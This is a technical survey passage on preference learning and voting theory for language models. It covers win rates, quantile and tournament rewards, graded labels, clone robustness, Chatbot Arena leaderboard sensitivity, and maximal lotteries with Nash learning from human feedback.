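Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a more general argument for win rates. They prove that a form of win rate is the only evaluation of a model that meets two conditions:

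- Preference-consistency: if there is one prompt, the model always returns y and its opponent always returns y′, then the evaluation is h(P(y, y′)) for some strictly increasing function h.
- Prevalence-consistency: the evaluation of a mixture is the average of the evaluations of its parts. If a model behaves like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its evaluation is 0.7 times the first model's plus 0.3 times the second's. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

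An example shows how the proof works. Suppose the model returns A or B with equal probability, and the opponent returns B or C with equal probability. By prevalence-consistency, we can split the model into one that always returns A and one that always returns B, and then split the opponent in the same way. This leaves four contests between fixed responses, each with a weight of 1/4. Preference-consistency gives the value of each contest, so the evaluation must be

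¼ · [h(0.6) + h(0.6) + h(0.5) + h(1)].

We can split any other set of prompts and responses in the same way, so the evaluation is always the average of h(P(y, y′)) over prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses. If h(P) = P, this average is the ordinary win rate, which is 0.675 here.

The conditions require h to increase but leave its shape open, and the shape can decide which response is better. Compare a model that always returns A with one that always returns B, when the opponent returns A, B and C equally often. Each meets a copy of itself a third of the time, so h(0.5) cancels, and A does better if

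h(0.6) − h(0.4) > h(1) − h(0.6).

With the ordinary win rate, the right-hand side is twice the left, so B does better. If h rises steeply around 0.5 and then levels off, A does better, as it does with majority labels. We cannot determine from preference data alone whether going from 60% to 100% of the vote is worth more than going from 40% to 60%, so the spacing problem remains, but for vote shares instead of ranks.

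If the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, the response with the highest reward has the best chance against every opponent, so it comes first under every h. But if training penalises departures from the base policy, h still affects how often the policy returns that response.

Prevalence-consistency is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Under the ordinary win rate, a gain of 10 percentage points on one prompt makes up for a loss of 10 points on an equally common prompt, whatever is at stake in each. No evaluation based only on comparisons can distinguish case I from case II. We could take this as a reason to collect other data rather than to conclude that only win rates matter.

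The shape of h made little difference when Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They tried win rates, their logarithms and their log-odds, with four values of β and three ways of estimating preferences, and none of the three shapes was consistently best. On one dataset, the trained models' win rates against the initial model ranged from 34% to 70%, and the best predictor of a model's win rate was how far training had reduced that model's own loss. A theoretically better objective may therefore bring no benefit if it is harder to optimise.

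Zhang and Ranganath also analyse a simpler method, fine-tuning a model only on the responses that annotators preferred. In the ideal case, training multiplies each response's probability by its win rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the base policy returns A, B and C equally often, the trained policy returns them 38%, 42% and 20% of the time. Its win rate against the base policy is 0.5 plus twice the variance of the responses' win rates. That comes to 54%, compared with 63% for a policy that always returns B.

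### Quantile rewards

Other methods start from a reward model and keep only the order of its scores. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, sample responses to each prompt from the base policy and define the reward of a response y as

q(y) = the share of base-policy responses that score no higher than y.

A response that outscores 90% of the base policy's responses gets 0.9, whether it leads them by a little or a lot. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the reward in IPO as the average probability of beating a response from the base policy. If the higher score wins every comparison, q is this same probability. It is therefore a Borda score in which the base policy supplies the menu and the reward model is the only voter. (It counts ties as full wins, but ties are rare when scores are continuous.)

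In the running example, the fitted rewards were 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. If the base policy returns each equally often, the quantile rewards are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The gap between A and C was four times the gap between B and A in the fitted rewards, but the two gaps are equal in the quantile rewards. The quantile rewards also don't reflect the annotators' disagreement about A and B, because the reward model always scores B higher.

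The purpose of the conversion is to make the training equation solvable. The best policy satisfies

β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y) − β · log Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's responses. If we knew Z, we could train on one response at a time by adjusting the policy until the two sides match. But rare responses with high rewards dominate this average, so samples give a poor estimate. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.1 and rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. DPO gets around this by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so that Z cancels.

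Quantiles have a known distribution. By definition, 30% of the base policy's responses have a quantile of at most 0.3, and likewise for every other value, so quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1. This gives

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1),

which is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1, β · log Z is about 0.77. Training therefore makes a response more likely if its quantile is above 0.77 and less likely if it is below, and no response becomes more than about ten times as likely as before. The result is close to sampling eleven responses from the base policy and returning the one with the highest score, a procedure that also uses only the order of the scores.

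Matrenok and colleagues compared the method with three others, training 225 models with each. DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length, used pairs of responses that the reward model had ranked. REBEL used the size of the difference between two rewards. The first four rows of the table show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers with those of a fixed model. The last row shows the share of tests that the models' programs passed on LeetCode problems. All figures are percentages.

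| Model and data | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | Quantile rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 20.9 | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

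Quantile rewards came first or tied for first in every row. They beat REBEL, which keeps the sizes of the gaps, by 4 to 10 points. This doesn't show that equal steps are better than the original gaps, because REBEL also differs by training on pairs.

The chat results provide even less evidence about spacing, because the best models used only one base-policy response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, so the reward depends only on whether a response scored at least as high as the base-policy response. Larger samples helped mainly when the training responses came from the base policy.

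Developers can also choose unequal steps by applying a function f to the quantile, since they can still calculate Z as the integral of exp(f(t)/β). Matrenok and colleagues tried log q in preliminary tests, where it did slightly worse. They acknowledge that the uniform shape may not suit every task. Quantiles become less informative when the policy improves so much that nearly all its responses outscore the base policy's, though updating the base policy would help.

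### Tournaments within a group

Another way to rank responses is to compare several from the current policy with each other. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, use it to train a model that writes long research reports. They argue that AI judges find it hard to give such reports consistent absolute scores, and that many reports end up with similar ones. Their method works as follows:

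1. The policy writes eight reports on the same question.
2. A program shuffles them into pairs, and an AI judge picks the better report in each pair, using criteria specific to the question. The winners get a point and go on to the next round, until one report is left.
3. The program repeats the tournament several times with new pairings and adds up the points.
4. It rescales the totals so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, and adds a point for correct formatting.

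In another version, the judge picks the best two reports from each group of four, and the tournament ends when two are left. Yang and colleagues compare both versions with a simpler method that judges all 28 pairs and uses each report's win rate as its reward.

If the judge always ranks the reports in the same order, each of these methods amounts to a scoring rule that gives each rank its average points over all possible pairings. For example, the best report in a tournament of pairs always wins three rounds. The second-best loses only to the best, which it meets in the first round with probability 1/7, in the second with probability 2/7 and in the final with probability 4/7, so it averages 1.43 points. The table gives the averages for all eight ranks, rescaled to run from 1 to 0.

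| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Tournament of pairs | 1 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Tournament of fours | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

When the judge compares every pair of reports, the rewards are equally spaced by rank, as in the Borda count. A tournament that compares reports in pairs puts more than half of the reward range between first and second place, while one that compares them in groups of four gives the top two the same reward. The format therefore determines the spacing, even though the judge only picks which reports are better.

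Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks. Before training, it scored 32.1. The table shows scores for the baselines and three of the ten tournament designs at two points in training.

| Reward | 600 steps | 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best method with absolute scores | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
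| Pairs, 3 tournaments | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Pairs, 4 tournaments | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Fours, 8 tournaments | 41.2 | 55.1 |

The best of ten tournament designs beat the strongest baseline by 4.4 points after 1,100 steps, but the ten averaged 51.8, only about a point above the baselines. Each result comes from a single training run, and scores rose and fell a lot with the number of tournaments. The same AI model was the judge in both training and the final evaluation. The evidence that tournaments help is therefore modest, and it doesn't show which spacing is best. The computational savings are easier to assess. Three tournaments of pairs need 21 judgments per question instead of 28, and cut training time from 89 to 68 hours.

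Yang and colleagues warn that the reward curve cannot show whether training has converged, because the comparison set keeps changing. The best report in each group gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however good or bad the group is. They therefore measured progress with an outside benchmark.

The running example shows how a moving comparison set can change the outcome. Suppose the policy starts by returning A, B and C equally often, a random annotator judges each pair, and the reward is a response's win rate within its group. At first B has the highest win rate and C the lowest. As training makes C rarer, B loses its easy wins. Once C makes up less than a fifth of the responses, A has the higher win rate, and without a penalty the policy eventually settles on A. With a fixed comparison distribution of equal shares, training would have favoured B throughout. (Nash learning, which also sets policies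 against each other, builds its objective on such contests.)

### What subtracting the group average does

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. This usually reduces noise without changing the average direction of training, because one response has no effect on the rewards of the others. In a tournament it does have an effect, since one response's win is another's loss. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that for groups of K responses, GRPO on average favours responses with a high value of

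own reward + α · total reward of the others, where α = −1/(K − 1).

α would have to be +1 to raise the group's average reward. GRPO instead favours responses that lower the others' rewards.

Win rates within a group always average one half, so the others' total is a constant minus the response's own win rate. The formula then reduces to K/(K − 1) times the response's own win rate, plus a constant. Training still moves towards responses that beat the current policy, but in groups of eight, win rates count 14% more than intended relative to other rewards. (Tournament-GRPO also rescales the points within each group, so this figure applies only approximately to it.)

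The effect is more harmful when the reward encourages variety. If two responses get the same bonus for being different from each other, the bonus disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to opinion questions. With two responses per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

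Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it causes in the group's average reward, and reduced the error to 0.08. This wouldn't work for win rates within a group. No response can change their average, so the policy would learn nothing.

### The same range for every prompt

Rank-based rewards have the advantage of not depending on the reward model's units. If we double every score or replace it with its exponential, the quantiles stay the same. One extreme score also cannot dominate training. A given β has the same effect on every prompt. With quantile rewards and β = 0.1, the best policy's responses are on average at the 90th percentile of the base policy's responses.

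The drawback of quantile rewards is that they run from 0 to 1 for important and trivial prompts alike. Suppose one prompt asks for a synonym and another asks for a safe dose of a drug. All the base policy's synonyms are acceptable, but some of its doses are dangerous. The trained policy still moves as far from the base policy to improve the synonyms as to improve the doses. Tournaments have the same problem, since they stretch the results to the full range even if the responses are almost equally good.

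Win rates from human annotators can have a narrower range. If annotators split evenly on every pair of synonyms, each synonym has a win rate of one half, and training doesn't change the policy. But if they all agree that one synonym is very slightly better than another, the gap in win rate is as large as it would be between a safe dose and a dangerous one.

How much information is lost by replacing scores with quantiles depends on what the scores meant. Gaps between Bradley–Terry rewards reflect how much annotators agree rather than how much is at stake, so replacing these rewards may lose little. The share of tests that a program passes is more meaningful. Suppose the worst and best programs pass 98% and 100% of the tests for one problem, and 0% and 100% for another. Going from worst to best is usually more valuable on the second problem, but quantile rewards treat the two improvements alike.

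### Graded labels

Developers can get some information about how strong a preference is by asking annotators whether a response is "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways of using such labels, all of which rely on numbers that developers choose by hand.

- Margins: the developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, experimented with subtracting a margin m from the difference in rewards, which changes the loss to −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − m). The margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".
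- Weights: the developers of HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded comparisons, multiplied the usual loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that a strong preference counted as much as three weak ones.
- Soft labels: Gunter and colleagues treated each label as a vote share, for example 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for the four grades.

Equal steps on one scale can be unequal on another. The soft labels fall by 10 percentage points at a time, but their log-odds are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the gap between the first two is 2.5 times the gap between the last two.

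These choices can determine which response gets the higher reward. Suppose annotators in the running example say "significantly better" when the utility gap is 9 or 10 and "slightly better" when it is 1 or 2. In case I, the 60% call A significantly better than B, and the 40% call B slightly better than A. In case II, the 60% call A slightly better, and the 40% call B significantly better. If A and B are the only responses, the fitted rewards differ as follows.

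| Method | Case I | Case II |
|---|---|---|
| No grades | A leads by 0.41 | A leads by 0.41 |
| Margins | A leads by 2.40 | A leads by 0.40 |
| Weights | A leads by 1.50 | B leads by 0.69 |
| Soft labels | A leads by 0.71 | B leads by 0.12 |

Training with weights or soft labels gives the better response the higher reward in both cases, which no method can do from rankings alone. Training with margins gives the worse response the higher reward in case II, because a larger margin increases a comparison's gradient only up to a limit. When A and B have equal rewards, the gradient has size 0.95 for a margin of 3 and 0.73 for a margin of 1. The majority's total gradient of 0.6 · 0.73 = 0.44 therefore exceeds the minority's 0.4 · 0.95 = 0.38.

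Afsharrad and colleagues learn the spacing from the data instead, using the logistic version of ordered probit. The difference in rewards, s = r(y) − r(y′), takes the place of the unobserved attitude, and the cut-points are thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ and so on. If a label covers the interval from ζ_k to ζ_(k+1), its probability is

σ(ζ_(k+1) − s) − σ(ζ_k − s),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the label that the annotator chose. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for preferring y′ mirror those for preferring y. With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, for example, A leads by 2.1 in case I and B leads by 0.4 in case II.

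Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two datasets and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks, for twelve overall scores. The symmetric version had the best score in seven, one of the methods with hand-set numbers in four, and another method with learned thresholds in one. This is a moderate advantage in accuracy, but the learned model was much better at predicting the labels themselves. On 448 test comparisons, its prediction was within one grade of the annotator's label 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to the other reward models after training, the best of them reached 48.7%.

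Learned thresholds also adapt to some errors in the labels. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade, accuracy hardly changed, even when they shifted every label. The symmetric version also made fewer errors than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 282 instead of 433, and the average reward gap in those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The smaller gap could simply reflect a smaller reward scale, since the two models need not use the same units. The penalty on large thresholds helps to set the scale, because without it training could keep lowering the loss by stretching all rewards and thresholds together.

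The good benchmark scores do not show that the grades are evenly spaced. The model's thresholds must be in order, and in the symmetric version they must mirror each other, but the gaps between them can otherwise be any size. The estimated spacing also depends on the logistic curve, just as the cut-points in ordered probit depend on the normal distribution.

The thresholds are also the same for all annotators and all prompts. If one annotator says "significantly better" about differences that another would call slight, the model treats the first annotator's preferences as stronger. A synonym rated "significantly better" than another counts as much as a drug dose rated "significantly better" than another, unless annotators consider the stakes when they choose a label.

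## How the sampled responses change rewards and leaderboards

In preference training, the options that annotators compare usually come from a language model. The developer samples a few responses to each prompt, and Halpern and colleagues point out that these often cluster around a small number of answers, each worded in many ways. If q(z) is the share of sampled responses that give answer z, the average win rate of a response y is

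sum over all answers z of q(z) · P(y, z).

The annotators determine P, the share of them who prefer one answer to another. But q, the distribution of sampled responses, depends on what the model tends to generate and on how the developer samples and filters its responses. Fitted rewards follow average win rates, so they depend on both P and q.

In the running example, B gets a higher reward than A if versions of C make up more than a fifth of the sample. Suppose the model gives answer C exactly a fifth of the time, and the developer samples ten responses. A gets the highest reward if at most one response is C, which happens in about 38% of such samples. B gets the highest reward if three or more are C, which happens in about 32%. A and B tie in the remaining 30%. A larger sample would reduce the role of luck, but the result would still depend on how often the model gives answer C.

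### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that adding a near-copy of a response should hardly change the rewards. They represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses are close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ above 0, there is a distance ε above 0 such that adding a response y′ within ε of an existing response y has two results:

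- The rewards of y and y′ differ by at most δ.
- The reward of every response that was already on the menu changes by at most δ.

The condition applies only when the win rates in the data match those in the population. In a small dataset, comparisons with a near-copy can provide new information about the original.

Unlike Tideman's condition for elections, the condition from Procaccia and colleagues protects every reward, not only the winner. It also defines clones by their content, not by how people rank them. B and C are clones in Tideman's sense even in case II, where every annotator values B nine points above C. Procaccia and colleagues assume that responses very close together have nearly the same utility for each annotator, so B and C would have to be some distance apart in case II. Their condition therefore allows C to affect the result.

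Ordinary Bradley–Terry training isn't robust in this sense. In Procaccia and colleagues' counterexample, 40% of annotators rank three responses a > b > c, 30% rank them c > a > b, and 30% rank them b > c > a. Annotators prefer a response to the one ranked just below it 91% of the time, and to the one two places below it 99% of the time. The table shows the win rates, with a comparison between identical responses counted as half a win.

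| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average | Average with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Response b usually beats response c, while response a usually loses to c, so adding a second copy of c moves b ahead of a. Developers can merge exact copies before training. Merging near-copies requires a similarity cut-off, and two responses that differ by slightly more than it allows would still be counted separately.

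### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues solve this by giving each response y a weight w(y), the share of the response space that is closer to y than to any other sampled response. They multiply the loss term for each comparison between y and y′ by w(y) · w(y′), and weight the penalty on squared rewards similarly. The fitted rewards then follow a weighted win rate, in which each opponent counts in proportion to its weight. As with MacAskill's measure over acts, near-copies share the weight that one response would have had alone.

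In the running example, suppose responses differ only in formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, with A at 0.2, B at 0.6 and C at 0.9. Then A is the nearest response to every point below 0.4, and C is the nearest to every point above 0.75. The table shows the effect of adding three near-copies of A at 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23.

| Weights and menu | A and its copies | B | C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
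| Equal weights, original menu | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | B |
| Equal weights, copies added | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | A |
| Nearest-region weights, original menu | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | B |
| Nearest-region weights, copies added | 41.5% | 33.5% | 25.0% | B |
| The same, with the scale ending at 0.92 | 45.1% | 36.4% | 18.5% | A |

With nearest-region weights, the copies hardly change anything. But in the last row, the developer has left out the part of the scale above 0.92, having decided that nobody would want a response that formal. C's weight falls below a fifth, so A gets the highest reward, although the responses and the annotators' preferences are the same as in the row above.

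Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted method approximates what training would give if annotators had compared every possible response, by substituting the nearest sampled response for each missing one. They also prove that the method is robust to approximate clones, provided the copies are close enough. In one illustration, responses are points in a square, and adding a point a tenth of a side away from an existing one raises their combined weight to 0.42, from 0.375 for the original point alone.

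To calculate the weights, a developer has to choose an embedding (a way of turning text into points), a measure of distance and a reference space. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer then has to decide when two responses count as close, instead of having to detect duplicates. An embedding might put "take 5 mg" very near "take 50 mg", although the difference could matter enormously to the reader. A strange response could also get a large weight just because it has no close neighbours. The proof assumes plenty of comparisons for every pair, but in practice a generated response may appear in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first.

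One experiment tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and simulated three types of annotator. The annotators' preferences followed the same pattern as in the counterexample, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. A second dataset added descriptions that focused on restaurants, which were near-copies of those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With ordinary training, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With weighted training, romance had the highest in both, and the rewards were roughly the same across the two datasets. Using a different reference space gave similar results.

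The experiment shows that the method can work on real text, but Procaccia and colleagues designed it so that clones would cause a problem. They say that the experiment does not show how common such clones are, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so sharply into topics.

### Approximate clones in elections

Election officials have only the ballots to go by, which makes robustness harder to achieve. Delemazure proves that no voting rule that follows the majority between two options can be fully independent of approximate clones. Suppose 100 voters rank a, b, c, another 100 rank c, b, a, and one voter ranks a, c, b. Every voter ranks b next to c, and all but one rank a next to b. If the rule treats both pairs as clones, whichever option wins leads to a contradiction:

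- If a wins, b should win when we remove a, but c beats b by 101 to 100.
- If b wins, c should win when we remove b, but a beats c by 101 to 100.
- If c wins, b should win when we remove c, but a beats b by 101 to 100.

With more voters, the one exception can be as small a share of the electorate as we like.

Delemazure also considers a weaker condition, which requires only that removing at least one of the two near-clones leaves the outcome unchanged. With three options and a single winner, ranked pairs and Schulze's method always satisfy this condition, and instant-runoff voting satisfies it if no more than a third of voters rank the third option between the near-clones. With four or more options, all three methods can fail it. But when there is a Condorcet winner, any method that always elects Condorcet winners satisfies the condition, since at least one of the near-clones must lose, and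 removing it leaves the Condorcet winner unbeaten.

These failures are less common in real data. Delemazure studied 1,070 Scottish local elections and 2,581 groups of five people who each ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise the group's opinions. The table shows how often removing either option in a pair left the result unchanged, for pairs that between 0% and 20% of voters separated (excluding perfect clones).

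| Method | AI-written statements | Scottish elections |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked pairs | 83% | 94% |
| Borda | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 73% | 84% |

Methods independent of perfect clones therefore also have an advantage of about 10 percentage points or more with imperfect clones. None of the Scottish elections had perfect clones, but nearly all the pairs of candidates that at most 20% of voters separated came from the same party. Among the groups that ranked AI-written statements, 36.5% had a pair of perfect clones, compared with 17.3% in random rankings of the same size. This may be partly because the statements were alike, but many groups also agreed on most of the ranking.

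### Ranking AI models

Leaderboards for AI models have a similar problem, with models in place of responses. Some rank models by a Borda score called mean win rate, which is the share of tasks or votes in which a model beats another, averaged over the other models. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to their prompt, and the operator uses the votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that when users disagree, this method effectively ranks models by Borda score.

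The match with Borda is exact only under suitable sampling, and Chatbot Arena shows some models much more often than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Uneven sampling would matter less if Bradley–Terry fitted perfectly, because the scores would then correctly predict the results between any two models.

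Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million votes and found that the fit is worst for closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their non-tied votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, so a predicted win rate of 70% would actually be about 76%. This is probably because people judge near-copies on the few details that differ, which makes the better one win more consistently.

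Adjusting for this barely changed the leaderboard order, but the adjustment only improves the predicted odds between relatives. Each relative still counts as a separate opponent for every other model, so a developer could still influence the order by adding clones.

### Adding and removing models

An early study of such effects looked at benchmarks that combine results from many tasks. We can think of each task as a voter that ranks the models. Removing a model that isn't the best on any task can therefore change which of the others comes first, as removing C does in the running example.

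*Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) examined seven benchmarks that use numerical scores and eleven that use rankings. The more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ordered the models, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to irrelevant changes. *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a software package for measuring this sensitivity, counts adding weak models as one such change. For rankings, this link makes sense because if every task put the models in the same order, adding another model could not reverse the order of any two.

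In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues tested how adding copies of models changes rankings, using over 100,000 votes for 55 models from Chatbot Arena. For each model, they looked for another model whose copies would help it most, then added up to ten copies with the same voting record as the original. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, though gains of one to seven were more typical. These changes come entirely from the scoring rule, because the copies only repeated the original's results and the existing votes stayed the same.

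Copying a model helps the target most when the target beats that model but its rivals do not, as with C for B in the running example. These results show what someone could achieve by choosing the copies carefully, not what ordinary submissions would do. A small change in score can also move a model up a few places. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies' scores differed by 17 points, and four other models fell between them.

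Rankings also depend on which prompts people write. Fleisig and colleagues point out that people can help a model by writing all their prompts in a language it handles unusually well, even if they vote honestly. The mix of prompts also changes without manipulation. On Chatbot Arena, the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that stops receiving votes keeps a score based on the old mix. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operator listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

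Rankings can also change when the list of models and the mix of prompts stay the same. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), removing a very small fraction of votes can change the top ranks on most of the platforms tested. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) reports substantial effects from changing fewer than 1% of comparisons in seven datasets. This sensitivity to individual votes would be a problem for close contests under any scoring rule.

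### Submitting many variants

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* distinguishes two ways a developer can benefit from submitting several versions of a model. The "new competitor" effect is the change in everyone's scores from having another opponent, which can help or hurt the developer. The "lottery ticket" effect is the chance that one of the versions gets a lucky score. With unlimited votes, only the new competitor effect would remain.

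Developers can exploit luck by publishing only their best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with margins of error of about 20 points. If these are 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 10. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20.

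Singh and colleagues estimated larger gains from simulations, but their figures are inconsistent, at about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 for twenty. Arena, the operator, replied that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. On Arena's scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, 3,000 votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high.

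Real variants usually differ in quality too. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is probably not all luck, so publishing the higher-scoring version partly means choosing the better model, which Arena argues a good benchmark should help developers do. Singh and colleagues also say that only a few companies knew they could test many variants privately, but Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

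We can tell the two effects apart by analysing the votes in two ways. If we delete a variant and its votes, refit the scores and find that other models change places, the variant was affecting their order. If the published variant does worse in votes cast after its release than in those used to select it, its original score was probably lucky.

The two effects also need different remedies. If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, Arena plans to label the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. This addresses luck, because the developer didn't use the new votes to choose the variant, but it does not stop near-copies from affecting other models' scores. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many a developer can test at once. Publishing every score would end selective reporting, but it could make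 the clone problem worse if the votes for all the variants also counted towards the leaderboard.

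## Objectives built on pairwise majorities, and the welfare they can lose

A reward model ranks responses by their average win rate, so its ranking depends on how often each opponent appears in the comparisons. Some methods instead use the same pairwise data to look for a response, or a random mixture of responses, that no alternative beats on average. These methods are less sensitive to which responses are compared, but they still choose between responses without information about how strongly people prefer one to another.

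### Maximal lotteries

These methods start from the majority margin,

M(x, y) = P(x, y) − P(y, x),

where P(x, y) is the share of annotators who prefer x to y. In the running example, the margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C, and 1 for B over C. We can treat the matrix of all margins as the payoffs of a game in which two players each pick a response, and the player who picks x receives M(x, y) from the player who picks y. The best strategy here is always to pick A, which beats both of the others.

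If majority preferences form a cycle, every response loses to some other response, so a player does better by choosing at random. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution p over responses that no other distribution q beats, meaning that if we draw one response from p and one from q, the average margin of the first over the second is at least zero. At least one maximal lottery always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Kreweras introduced the idea, and Fishburn developed it in 1984.

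For a cycle of three, the calculation is short. Suppose x beats y by a margin of d₁, y beats z by d₂, and z beats x by d₃. The lottery must break even against each response:

- against x: p(z) · d₃ = p(y) · d₁
- against y: p(x) · d₁ = p(z) · d₂
- against z: p(y) · d₂ = p(x) · d₃

So the probabilities of x, y and z are in the ratio d₂ : d₃ : d₁. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

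Fishburn's seven voters form such a cycle, with margins of 3/7 for c over b, 3/7 for b over a and 1/7 for a over c. The maximal lottery therefore gives a and c probability 3/7 each and b probability 1/7. Removing the losing option x reversed the Borda order of these three, but it does not change the lottery, which beats x by an average margin of 0.43. In general, removing an option that has no chance of winning leaves a maximal lottery unchanged.

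Oddly, the formula can also lower an option's probability when that option gains support. Suppose a's lead over c grows from one vote to three, and the other margins stay the same. All three margins are then equal, so each option gets a probability of 1/3. Option a's probability falls from 43% to 33% because the lottery now picks b, which beats a, more often to offset a's larger lead over c.

Exact copies of a response share the probability that the original would have had alone, so nobody can gain by adding them. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how close they are. Suppose 49.9% of annotators prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks B. If someone then adds a lightly edited version of A that 50.1% prefer to B, and annotators split evenly between the two versions of A, the lottery never picks B.

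### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in a method called Nash learning from human feedback. The method chooses the policy whose win rate against its strongest opponent is as high as possible, where the win rate is the probability that an annotator prefers the policy's response to the opponent's. With a single prompt and no penalty for departing from the base policy, the result is a maximal lottery.

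In practice, each player pays a penalty for moving away from the base policy π₀. One player chooses π to maximise, and the other chooses π′ to minimise,

P(π, π′) − β · KL(π, π₀) + β · KL(π′, π₀).

This game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. Each player's policy is the best reply to the other's, so the probability of a response y is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(w(y)/β),

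where w(y) is the win rate of y against the trained policy itself. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) has the same formula, but with win rates against a fixed comparison distribution.

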